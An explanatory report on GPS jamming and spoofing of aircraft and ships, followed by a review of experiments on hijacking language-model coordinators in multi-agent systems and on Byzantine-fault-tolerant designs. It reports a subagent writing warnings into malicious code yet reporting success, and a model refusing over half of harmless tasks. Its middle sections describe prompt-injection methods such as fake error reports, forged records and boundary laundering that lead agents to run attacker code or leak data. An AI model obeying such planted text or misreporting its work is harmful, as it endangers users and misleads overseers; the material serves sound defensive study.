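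Navigation satellites transmit from more than 20,000 kilometres away with a strength comparable to a couple of light bulbs, according to the CNN report *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). A transmitter on the ground can easily overpower their signals. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, so the receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing sends imitation signals that the receiver accepts as real. If these all arrive late by the same amount, the receiver sets its clock wrongly but still calculates the same position. Unequal delays change the calculated position. The imitation signals can also carry a false date.

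Most receivers pick up more than the four satellites they need to calculate position and time, and can test whether the extra signals agree with the result. Like the residual check in power grids, this test can expose one faulty satellite but not a complete set of false signals that all agree on the same wrong place and time. In practice, the false signals are often less consistent because the aircraft receives real ones as well. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a presentation by a Boeing engineer, notes that the cross-checks on board were designed for signal failures and that nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing.

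Jamming therefore corresponds to silence at the centre of a command system, and spoofing to false data there. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, says that aircraft usually detect jamming and alert the crew but give no specific alert for spoofing. The guide also says that governments do most of the spoofing, during or before a conflict, and that airliners are affected without being the target. The usual targets are drones and missiles.

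### How many aircraft and ships it affects

Published counts of GPS interference differ widely because they measure different things. IATA, the airlines' association, records how often aircraft lose the GPS signal, and its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures do not identify spoofing, and IATA is still developing a measure for it.

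Murphy gives a much higher figure from 886 Boeing 777s and 787s that carry an event monitor. Between June 2024 and May 2025, these aircraft showed symptoms of interference on 90,532 of 305,510 flights, or about 30 percent. Of the affected flights, 72 percent lost the signal, 19 percent had position errors and 9 percent had a wrong date or time. These long-haul jets may cross conflict regions more often than the average airliner, and the monitor also counts milder symptoms, such as too few satellites.

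OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, reported in *GPS Spoofing* (2024) that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day in August. In April 2026, Hunt cited a Zurich researcher who runs a tracking service and estimated that about 900 flights a day had GPS interference of any kind. The two methods differ, so this may not be a real fall, but interference with flights does seem to be growing more slowly. Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, then 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026).

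Interference with satellite navigation at sea rose sharply with the war with Iran. On the war's first day, 28 February 2026, it disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships, according to the shipping analysts Windward (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Ships falsely appeared to be at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues threat reports to merchant ships, also noted position offsets and faults in ship tracking.

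The newest figure comes from an expert witness at a UK parliamentary hearing, who said that 970 ships a day were jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). Most of these ships almost certainly weren't passing through the strait. *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, the British office that monitors merchant shipping in the region, counts only 1,450 complete transits between 28 February and 6 August. The witness's figure presumably includes ships at anchor and in the wider Gulf. UKMTO's count may also miss ships that have switched off their broadcasts or appear to be on land, because it relies on the positions that ships broadcast, which normally come from their satellite receivers.

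### A false terrain warning at 37,000 feet

CANSO's guide describes a June 2024 incident in an unnamed region of airspace beside a conflict zone. An airliner was cruising at 37,000 feet when its terrain warning system gave a false alert that it was about to hit the ground. The crew climbed immediately, without permission from air traffic control, while another aircraft was flying in the opposite direction at 38,000 feet. The airliner reached 37,400 feet before descending again, which reduced the vertical separation to 600 feet instead of the required 1,000. Controllers had noticed the climb early and told the crew about the other aircraft.

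The aircraft's barometric altimeter uses air pressure rather than satellite signals. Because no mountain reaches 37,000 feet, comparing the altimeter reading with the terrain warning would have shown that the warning was false. But crews may have only seconds to respond to a real warning, so they are trained to climb first, and the false signal made that response hazardous.

Controllers in the region filed 2,653 interference reports in 2024 and classified 799 as spoofing. Terrain warnings sounded in 32 cases, nine aircraft climbed without clearance, and one climb broke the separation rule. Although there were few such climbs, CANSO considers them the most serious effect on air traffic control. A terrain warning also takes priority over the collision warning system, so a false one can suppress a true alert about an aircraft ahead.

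Spoofing also preceded a fatal accident. On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 lost GPS on its way to Grozny in Russia and then received false positions. The crew got a false terrain warning, and the flight recorder captured a shift in time. The crew repeatedly asked for radar directions while the controller offered a satellite-based approach. As the aircraft left the area, a missile struck it and caused its later crash near Aktau, which killed 38 people. The interference made the flight harder to manage in roughly the half hour before the missile hit, but the guide does not claim that it led to the strike.

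### How the backup inherits the error

A pilot who distrusts the satellite position can turn to other instruments, but many of them also depend on satellite signals. The clock is the least visible example, and Murphy notes that many onboard functions use the system time and date without checking them. Controllers and pilots exchange text messages over a data link, and each message carries the aircraft's time. If that time is wrong, the ground system may end the connection, forcing them back to voice radio. Time errors also last longer than other symptoms. Among the monitored Boeing flights, 94 percent of those that lost the signal recovered it before landing, but only 77 percent of those with a wrong date or time recovered.

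Interference with satellite signals can also disrupt ground equipment. In August 2024, all the aircraft on one controller's radar screen jumped back to earlier positions for about five seconds, and two disappeared. Engineers found that the interference had affected three of the five radars, because those three took their time from satellites. This meant they were not a fully independent check on satellite navigation, even though radar finds aircraft by reflected radio waves. Engineers disconnected the satellite antennas and set the radars' internal clocks by a ground-based reference instead.

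The inertial unit is the most important backup on board. It measures the aircraft's acceleration and rotation and uses them to calculate its position from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can spoof it by radio, but its small errors accumulate, typically to a mile or so per hour. Manufacturers therefore often use GPS to correct the inertial position continually, which means that a false GPS position makes the inertial position wrong too.

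Suppose that the inertial unit moves its position a tenth of the way towards the GPS position at each update, and that a false signal puts the aircraft 10 miles to one side. The blended position is about 6.5 miles off after ten updates and 9.6 miles off after thirty. The gap between the blended and GPS positions shrinks from 10 miles to 3.5 and then 0.4, so a monitor that compares them shows closer agreement the longer the spoofing lasts. If the pilot then switches GPS off, the inertial unit still tracks the aircraft's movement accurately, but from the wrong starting position. Real units use more complicated weights and may reject a sudden jump, but a gradual shift can go undetected.

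A hot standby that copies a false ambulance position from the primary system has the same error. CANSO warns that the problem is growing because software increasingly relies on satellite navigation, even in systems meant as a fallback for it. One such system locates aircraft by comparing when their signals reach several ground stations, but most of those stations synchronise their clocks by GPS.

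The crew can switch off the blending, but they have to do it in time. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), convened by OPSGROUP, advises crews to prepare by turning off the hybrid inertial mode, setting the clock to internal time and removing GPS from the flight management computer. The last step protects only that computer's position, because the terrain warning system and weather radar receive the GPS position separately. The workgroup therefore also suggests disabling the look-ahead terrain warning at cruising altitude where approved procedures allow it.

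Pilots who hear false warnings every week get used to silencing them, and may then ignore a warning about a real mountain. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that he feared crews would lose trust in critical safety systems.

### Comparing the defences

**Authenticated signals** let receivers reject forged navigation messages. Galileo, the European satellite system, digitally signs its messages, but a signature does not show how long a message took to arrive. Someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay can still mislead a receiver that checks only signatures. Authentication also does not prevent jamming. Its main benefit may be that much of the false data becomes missing data, which crews notice and for which aircraft already have procedures.

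Equipment that better resists spoofing will take years to spread. Murphy expects the first certifiable standard for receivers that use several frequencies and satellite systems in early 2027. Work has only just begun on a standard for antennas that can weaken signals from a suspicious direction. These antennas would help because satellites are overhead and most spoofers are on or near the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration has more to do against spoofing and jamming of aviation communications, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 summary by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

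A second satellite receiver of the same kind adds little, because it receives the same false signal. **Sensors that work on different physical principles** are more useful. Nuclear early-warning systems use them too, checking for a missile attack with both satellites and radar. IATA recommends that crews compare their position with ground-based radio beacons, the inertial unit, what they can see outside and what air traffic control sees on radar. To mislead all of these in the same direction, an attacker would need several kinds of equipment and would have to keep them consistent. The comparison works only if the sensors are independent, so someone has to trace where each one gets its time and corrections.

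Keeping alternatives to satellite navigation requires money and skill. Authorities must maintain old radio beacons that few flights need on a normal day, and crews must practise with them. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has urged ships to make sure they can navigate without GPS, and some shipping companies are telling captains to retrain in basic navigation. The alternatives are also much less capable. According to The National, Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the parliamentary hearing that soldiers still train with map and compass, but that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space. He said no when asked whether fighting without those systems would be efficient and effective.

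**A backup inertial unit kept separate from GPS** is less accurate than one blended with it, but it stays independent. A unit that drifts by a mile an hour may be three miles off after three hours alone, which is tolerable over an ocean but useless for landing in fog. An aircraft with two or more units could blend one with GPS for everyday accuracy and keep another separate as a check. The separate unit only has to be accurate enough to show that the main position is badly wrong.

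A system can also limit how fast an input may change a decision. An airliner at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so a position that moves 60 miles in a second is false, whatever its source. The navigation computer can hold its previous course and request confirmation. A dispatch coordinator could be limited to reassigning a few ambulances a minute on satellite positions alone. Such a limit delays the response when the change is real, so it is unsuitable for a terrain warning near the ground.

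An attacker can stay under the limit by moving the position slowly. At a tenth of a mile a minute, the false position is six miles off after an hour and never makes an impossible jump. But during a slow attack, the gap between the false position and that of an unblended inertial unit grows over time. Even if the unit drifts at a mile an hour in the same direction as the false signal, the gap reaches two miles after 24 minutes. An alarm set at two miles would alert the crew when their displayed position was 2.4 miles wrong. If the inertial unit were blended with GPS, the gap might never reach two miles.

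## Hijacking the coordinating model: experiments on systems of AI agents

False text can give a new task to a coordinator built on a language model, because the model receives both its instructions and its data as text. A false satellite position, by contrast, can send an aircraft the wrong way but can't give its navigation computer a new task. The public experiments on hijacking coordinators mostly use office and programming software in which one AI model directs several others. This software is very different from a dispatch room, but it has the same chain of inputs, coordinator and executors.

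### How the coordinator chooses the next agent

Suppose a user asks such a system to summarise a report that a supplier has sent by email. The coordinator, which developers usually call the orchestrator, has the request and a list of executors, which they call subagents. One reads files, one browses the web, one writes programs and one runs them. The coordinator picks the file reader and writes it a short instruction. The file reader returns either the text of the report or an explanation of why it could not open the file. The software adds this reply to a running history, which the coordinator reads before picking the next subagent. This repeats until the coordinator declares the task finished.

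Subagents reply to the coordinator with data, such as the text of the report, and metadata, such as status reports, error messages and notes on progress. The coordinator chooses the next subagent largely on the basis of the metadata. If the file reader replies that the report is a scanned image, the coordinator calls a subagent that can read images. This flexibility is a major reason to use a language model as coordinator, since a conventional program would stop at the first error its programmers had not foreseen.

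A document can contain text that looks like an error message. The software marks which words came from the user and which came from a tool, but the model receives those marks as more input. Training makes the model likely to respect the marks but doesn't guarantee that it will. Designers can't tell the coordinator to ignore every instruction in a report, because real error messages often contain instructions, such as to ask for a password or try another program.

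Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read. In a system of several agents, it can lead to the confused deputy problem, named after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, in which a trusted component passes on an outsider's request as its own. An agent that reads files may have no dangerous powers, but it repeats the outsider's text in its own report, and the coordinator acts on that report. In an ambulance service, a transcription agent could write a caller's claim about a closed road into its status report, and the coordinator would then receive the claim with no sign that it came from a stranger.

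Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that agents give outside material the trust that belongs to the user. Chu alone classified the papers, so the claim that all these attacks share one cause deserves some caution.

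### The experiments of 2025

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested what an attacker could do by controlling only a web page or file that the user's ordinary request would lead the system to open. The experiments assumed that all the agents were benign and that the attacker could not communicate with the system directly or change its software. The attacker's aim was to make the system run a program that gave him remote control of the user's computer, or to copy private data from that computer.

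The experiments used three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with as few changes as possible. AutoGen offers several types of coordinator. Magentic-One chooses each subagent and keeps a separate ledger of the task, Selector chooses without a ledger, and Round-Robin calls the subagents in a fixed order. CrewAI and MetaGPT ran with their default coordinators.

In the main test, the web page held a fake error report that steered the system towards the subagent that runs programs. The researchers had altered that subagent to record the attempt instead of running the harmful program. They tested three styles of error report and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of coordinator and model. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

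| Coordinator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports average hijacking rates across models of 45 to 64 percent for the five coordinators, but simple means of the entries range from about 49 to 77 percent. The averages also obscure large differences between models. MetaGPT's coordinator was hijacked in nine runs out of ten with one model and almost never with another.

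Round-Robin did no better than the others, even though an attacker cannot change its order of subagents. The subagent that runs programs still gets its turn, and it can see part of what the other subagents have written. Fixing the order therefore gives little protection if outside text can still influence what each subagent does on its turn.

The models' tendency to refuse harmful requests did not prevent the attack. When the researchers openly asked the systems to run such a program, GPT-4o refused 72 percent of the time and never complied, but it ran the program in 58 to 90 percent of the hijacking runs. Three older prompt-injection templates, which address the model directly, succeeded in at most 1 percent of runs.

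The logs show that one agent's refusal may not protect the whole system. In one AutoGen run, the programming subagent refused to write harmful code. The file reader then produced some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the next subagent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the programming subagent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the coordinator. The coordinator relied on this metadata rather than the warnings in the code, and ordered the subagent to run the code.

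The attack still worked in 27 to 36 percent of AutoGen runs when the page was presented as a screenshot with no machine-readable text. Triedman and colleagues also tested data theft, because many companies run such systems in a sealed environment, where control of the machine is less useful to an attacker. With GPT-4o throughout, CrewAI sent out a user's personal data in 37 percent of runs when the attack came in a file and 27 percent when it came from a web page.

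### What newer models resist

All four of those models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. In measurements from 2026, the best recent models resist planted instructions much better, but a system of agents can still fail even when its coordinator is strong.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapts a standard set of prompt injection tests to systems with a coordinator and two to four subagents. Without any added defence, the attacks succeeded in 36.1 percent of 949 cases with GPT-4.1, 24.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 percent with Claude Fable 5 and zero with GPT-5.5. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, was only 2.1 percent, probably because it fails at most tasks, including the attacker's. The paper warns against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because the tests use a fixed set of attacks.

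*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful act and leave no sign of it in the model's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 tries against Opus 4.5 and eight against Gemini. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a real attacker would usually do worse. The competition tested single agents, not coordinators.

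Tests on whole systems found higher success rates. In a system of six agents, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that 31 percent of injections between agents succeeded, as did 28 percent of attacks that spread from one agent to the coordinator. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports success rates of 81 to 86 percent for attacks on the planner, the agent that divides up the work, across three models, including the small GPT-5-mini. The hijacked planner called fewer agents than it should have, so the poisoned plan took effect before anything verified it. Success rates varied much more between types of attack than between models, which suggests that system layout mattered more than model choice. None of these 2026 studies reran the attack by Triedman and colleagues, so their figures don't show a rate of improvement.

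In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested recent models in two widely used programming products. In Claude Code, Opus 5 coordinated and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 read the files. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol coordinated and GPT-5.6 Terra read the files. The system had to answer 180 questions about invented facts from a store of files where the researchers had planted forged records. Each forgery had two visible flaws. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked the registration line that all genuine records had.

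An explicit instruction planted in a file failed in every setup tested. A forged note in the name of a senior archivist worked more often, although it made no request. When the coordinator, Opus 5, read the files itself, it adopted the false answer on 1 of 180 questions. When a Haiku 4.5 subagent read them, the system adopted it on 20. Combining several kinds of forgery raised the count to 75 with Haiku 4.5 as the reader, but it stayed at 1 when Opus 5 read alone. In Codex, the archivist's note succeeded 0 times when the coordinator read the files and 44 times when the weaker model did. The note almost never worked when the subagent was the same strong model as the coordinator, so delegation alone was not the cause.

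A strong reader helps only if the forgery has a flaw and the reader finds it, which doesn't always happen. When the flaws were removed from a simple correction notice, Opus 5 reading alone was wrong on 175 of the 180 questions. Codex's coordinator was wrong on 172 even with the flaws left in. The experiment also measured wrong answers to two-option questions, which are less serious than running an attacker's program.

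Claude Code's logs show that, as with the report on the Chinese ship, the summary often left out the detail that would have raised doubts. Opus 5 noted the missing registration line every time it read the combined forgeries itself, but Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. The system gave the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the other 84. The omission can't fully explain the false answers, however, because there was no such link between missing warnings and wrong answers with the archivist's note.

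### How a displayed name sways the coordinator

A coordinator also assigns jobs to subagents, and it usually sees a label for each subagent, such as the model's name and maker. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an attacker could exploit these labels. It tested 16 systems, each combining one of eight coordinating models with one of three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents.

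Each task offered the coordinator four subagents. One had a risky goal, such as following the attacker's instructions or ignoring an obvious danger, while the other three served the user. The labels showing each subagent's model family could be true, hidden or swapped. The researchers built 63 variants of each of 30 scenarios and obtained 27,826 valid runs. In one scenario, a user wants to free disk space with a cleaning tool that in fact deletes every cache directory. In one run of this scenario with swapped labels, the coordinator gave the job to a subagent falsely labelled as belonging to the coordinator's own model family. The true family member only inspected the tool, and another subagent checked the work after the deletion.

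The coordinator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9 percent of tasks with true family labels and 74.6 percent with reversed labels. The difference was smaller for the system's actions, which the risky answer determined in 18.1 percent of tasks with true labels and 25.3 percent with reversed labels. Labels may not explain all of these differences, because the set of models behind the labels also changes in the paper's worked examples.

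When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the coordinator still acted on the risky answer in an average of 72.0 percent of runs across the 16 systems, with a range of 48 to 100 percent. But contradicting evidence never appeared in 73.2 percent of tasks when the coordinator could choose how many subagents to ask, or in 48.8 percent when it had to ask all four. An AI model judged the runs, and its judgments agreed well but not perfectly with those of experts on a sample of 96.

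Asking more subagents helped less than one might expect. When all four answered and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available 84.0 percent of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0 percent of the time. Because the coordinator often failed to use evidence it already had, extra reports will not fix the problem.

Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one coordinating model, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, supplied proof that the labels were genuine, or required a check before any change to the user's files. The table shows the harm scores at the end of the task, and higher scores are worse.

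| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proven genuine | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels helped most consistently of the three, improving 20 of 24 measurements, including how often the coordinator noticed a risk. But final harm fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two. Verifying that the labels were genuine increased harm in all three harnesses. A verified label shows which model is answering, but that model can still give bad advice if an attacker has corrupted what it reads.

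### Training and filters

Stopping nearly every attack on a known list is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows how it works and keeps adjusting his text until something succeeds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against such adaptive attacks, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

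The simplest defences add a warning to the model's instructions. One marks which text the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the outside material. Known attacks got past these defences about 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks, which are designed to overcome a specific defence, succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Wang and Mannby tried a similar remedy and cut wrong answers from 15 in 40 to one in 40 by telling the system that its files might be unreliable. Nobody then rewrote the forgeries to overcome that warning, so it may also fail against adaptive attacks.

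Developers can also train the model to resist planted instructions by showing it many examples and rewarding it for ignoring them. This makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out, because the model has learned a tendency from examples and an attacker can look for text unlike any of them. Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested relied on training, and none of the 12 proved robust. The low attack success rates for recent models suggest that developers have made progress since then, at least against planted text that is recognisable as an instruction.

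A model that has learned to be suspicious may also refuse harmless tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 such tasks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who suspect that the model was reacting to features of a well-known security test. If so, users would see fewer refusals in ordinary work.

A filter is a separate program or model that inspects incoming text and removes anything that looks like an instruction. It adds a processing step, loses some content and does not guarantee protection. Dziemian and colleagues include filters among the defences that adaptive attackers and human testers continue to bypass. Coordinators are particularly difficult to protect with filters because the harmful text may arrive inside a subagent's report, which does not look like outside material. An ambulance service would also have trouble deciding what to remove, because crews need some of the instructions that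 callers give, such as to use the back gate.

### Fixing the plan and separating control from data

A stronger approach is to decide what the system will do before it reads anything from outside. For an emergency call, the plan might be to extract the address, find the nearest free ambulance and send it there. If software carries out exactly these steps, nothing the caller says can add another one, such as recalling a different crew. However, the caller can still influence the values used in each step. Similarly, if the plan is to send a document to the address given in an email, anyone who can alter the email can change where the document goes.

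CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore controls the values as well. It uses two language models. The privileged model receives only the user's request and a description of the available tools, and it writes the plan as a short computer program. The quarantined model extracts what the plan needs from the outside material, but it cannot use any tools. An ordinary program runs the plan and records where each value came from. Before each action, it can apply rules such as a ban on sending private data to a recipient who has no right to read it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test, and the system completed about as many tasks as before.

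CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail between agents. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both treated the instruction as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator then put the summary into its instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted text and added an email to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and it is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the coordinator as the deputy.

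They also prove that the problem affects any system of two or more agents in which one agent has a tool that returns outside material. They call a system secure in this sense if only trusted information determines which actions its plan can contain. If the agent with the tool directs a subagent, some request will make it read the outside material and include it in the subagent's instruction. If the agent is itself a subagent, it returns the material to its coordinator, which can include it in the next instruction. In both cases, outside text becomes part of an order. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to carry out such requests, as useful agents generally are. It shows that a route exists, but not how often an attacker will find it.

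The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every order between agents into two channels: one for the instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and one for outside values, which that model never receives. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases with no defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent separately and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL defences was a case of boundary laundering.

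These tests used fixed attacks, and the study reports no adaptive ones. The security claim depends more on the system's design than on its score, so gaps in the design matter most. If a plan contains branches, outside data can still determine which one the system follows. The interpreter can also miss some indirect effects of untrusted data on values it treats as trusted. The method assumes that each subagent has only one superior, which would not fit a command network in which units talk to one another. It also doesn't protect against false data. If a forged address arrives through the proper channel, the system will send the ambulance to the wrong street even though the plan is secure.

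These protections make the system considerably less useful. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the system had committed to a plan before it saw the data. Sometimes a subagent could not find the records for the requested machine or dates and returned similar ones instead, and the plan continued without anyone noticing. A service that handles routine calls could probably write adequate plans in advance, but one that faces a flood or a large fire would more often need the flexibility that CaMeL removes.

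### Limiting the coordinator's powers

Least privilege is the rule that every component should have only the permissions it needs for its job. If the agent that reads messages can't run programs, a hijacker who captures it can't use it to run them. This protection holds only if something outside the model enforces the limits. In Claude Code, Wang and Mannby could remove the coordinator's file tools, so it couldn't open files. In Codex, they could only instruct the coordinator to delegate and then check that it had done so.

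Dividing permissions may not, by itself, reduce performance much. When Peters-Gill and colleagues split one agent's tools among several specialised subagents, the share of harmless tasks completed hardly changed, at 71.7 percent compared with 71.0. However, the coordinator can still reach all the tools by giving the subagents orders, so an attacker will try to hijack the coordinator or find a harmful use for a permission that some subagent needs. The data thefts that Triedman and colleagues carried out show that a sealed environment protects the computer outside it but not the personal data inside. In an ambulance service, the coordinator must be able to send vehicles, and a hijacker could misuse that power.

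For actions that can't be undone, a system can require approval from a person or a separate program that the coordinator cannot control. The study by Mao and colleagues shows why approval has to come before the action. When a correction arrived before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4 percent of tasks, compared with 56.5 percent when it arrived later. Once the system had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1 percent of cases.

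Approval ensures that no such act happens without a decision made outside the model, but that decision can still be wrong. The successful attackers in the competition mostly kept signs of the attack out of the agent's final answer, so an approver who relies on the coordinator's summary may see nothing wrong. The approval screen should show the exact order, taken from the command channel, beside the original evidence.

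This slows the work, and each act added to the list slows it further. In one harness, the compulsory check that Mao and colleagues tested raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. An ambulance service could not accept such a delay for each dispatch, but dispatches do not need the check, because a dispatcher can redirect a vehicle sent to the wrong address. Closing a call as resolved is more dangerous, since the call may get no further attention. A second person could confirm those closures without delaying any crew.

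An attacker who knows which actions need approval can try to do damage using only those that don't. Chu points out that harm can come from a combination of individually authorised actions. A hijacked coordinator might move ambulances out of a district one at a time, each for a plausible reason, until none is left. If the service checked each order separately, it would approve them all, so it also needs a limit on the total, such as a minimum number of vehicles per district that only a supervisor can lower.

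## Several coordinators instead of one: experiments on agreement among AI agents

A coordinator with limited powers is still a single target, and whoever captures it can use those powers. An ambulance service could instead run several coordinators and have its vehicles follow an order only if enough of them support it. Suppose it runs four and can tolerate the capture of one. If an attacker has a one percent chance of capturing each coordinator, and the captures are independent, the chance of capturing two or more is about 0.06 percent. To get this benefit, the service needs a reliable way for the coordinators to agree, and one attack must not be able to capture several of them. Conventional software has had good methods of agreement for decades, but language models seem to be much worse at agreeing by discussion, and they often make the same mistakes as one another.

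### How many coordinators a group needs

Unlike a crashed coordinator, which sends nothing, a hijacked one can keep running and send contradictory messages. It might tell one member of the group that ambulance 12 is going to the tram stop and another that it is going to the station. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a story by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in which Byzantine generals must agree on whether to attack even though some are traitors. A damaged circuit can cause the same fault without any attacker.

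Let n be the number of coordinators and f the number of failures that the group should survive. The group can't wait for all n to answer, because f of them may have failed, so it has to act once a quorum of n − f agree. Any two quorums share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members.

If coordinators fail only by crashing, any two quorums need just one member in common. If one quorum assigns ambulance 12 to the tram stop, the quorum that makes the next decision will then include a coordinator that has a record of this. The overlap, n − 2f, must therefore be at least 1, so the smallest possible n is 2f + 1. To survive one crash, the service needs three coordinators and a quorum of two. Liskov (2010) explains in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that the f coordinators that did not answer may only be slow, and up to f of those that did answer may crash afterwards, so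 at least f + 1 must record every order.

If coordinators can send false messages, a single member shared by two quorums may be faulty. To tolerate f faulty coordinators, any two quorums must therefore share at least f + 1 members, so that at least one is sound. With n coordinators and quorums of n − f, two quorums share at least n − 2f members, so n must be at least 3f + 1. To survive one hijacking, the service needs four coordinators and a quorum of three. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two members, and at most one of those is faulty.

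Three coordinators would not be enough if one were hijacked. With a quorum of two, a hijacked coordinator A could vote with B to send ambulance 12 to the tram stop and with C to send it to the station, so both orders would have a quorum. Raising the quorum to three would prevent this, but A could then stop all dispatch by staying silent.

The number of members a group needs can depend on signatures and timing. Without digital signatures, B can't prove to C what A told it, and the group needs four members even if every message arrives on time. With signatures and a known limit on delays, three can be enough, because B and C can forward A's signed messages to each other and discover the contradiction before they act. But an attacker can defeat this arrangement by jamming the link between B and C for longer than the limit, and a command system may have to work while being jammed. *Practical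 Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol that uses 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones and doesn't depend on a time limit to keep its decisions consistent. Late messages can delay the protocol but can't make it issue two conflicting orders.

### How the group removes a hijacked leader

Four coordinators that assigned ambulances at the same moment would often choose the same vehicle, so most of these protocols have a leader that puts requests in order. A permanent leader would again be a single point of control. The protocol for crashes that Liskov and Brian Oki developed in the 1980s therefore rotates leadership through numbered terms, which Liskov calls views. Coordinator A leads in term 1, B in term 2, and so on. The other members start the next term if the leader's heartbeat stops for too long.

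Every message between members carries the term number. A member that receives an old number discards the message and replies with the current number, which blocks a former leader that was slow but honest. A member that receives a higher number than its own assumes it has missed records and fetches them. A hijacked coordinator could exploit this by announcing a new term with itself as leader, so Castro and Liskov's protocol requires a new leader to show votes from a quorum.

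Suppose that a group of four is in term 5, and that an attacker has hijacked A, the leader.

1. A call comes in. A sends B and C conflicting proposals and sends D nothing. When the members compare what they received, no proposal has the support of three, so the group issues no order.
2. The call-taking software gets no answer and sends the call to all four coordinators. B, C and D each start a timer.
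3. When the timers run out, B, C and D stop accepting A's proposals and vote for term 6. Each attaches its record of any recent order that may already have reached a crew.
4. B, whose turn it is, collects the three votes, including its own, and publishes them as proof that it leads. It then repeats the orders in the attached records, so that every crew keeps its present job.
5. B proposes an ambulance for the waiting call, and C and D agree. The crew's terminal accepts the order once two coordinators have signed identical copies, because at least one of the two must be sound.

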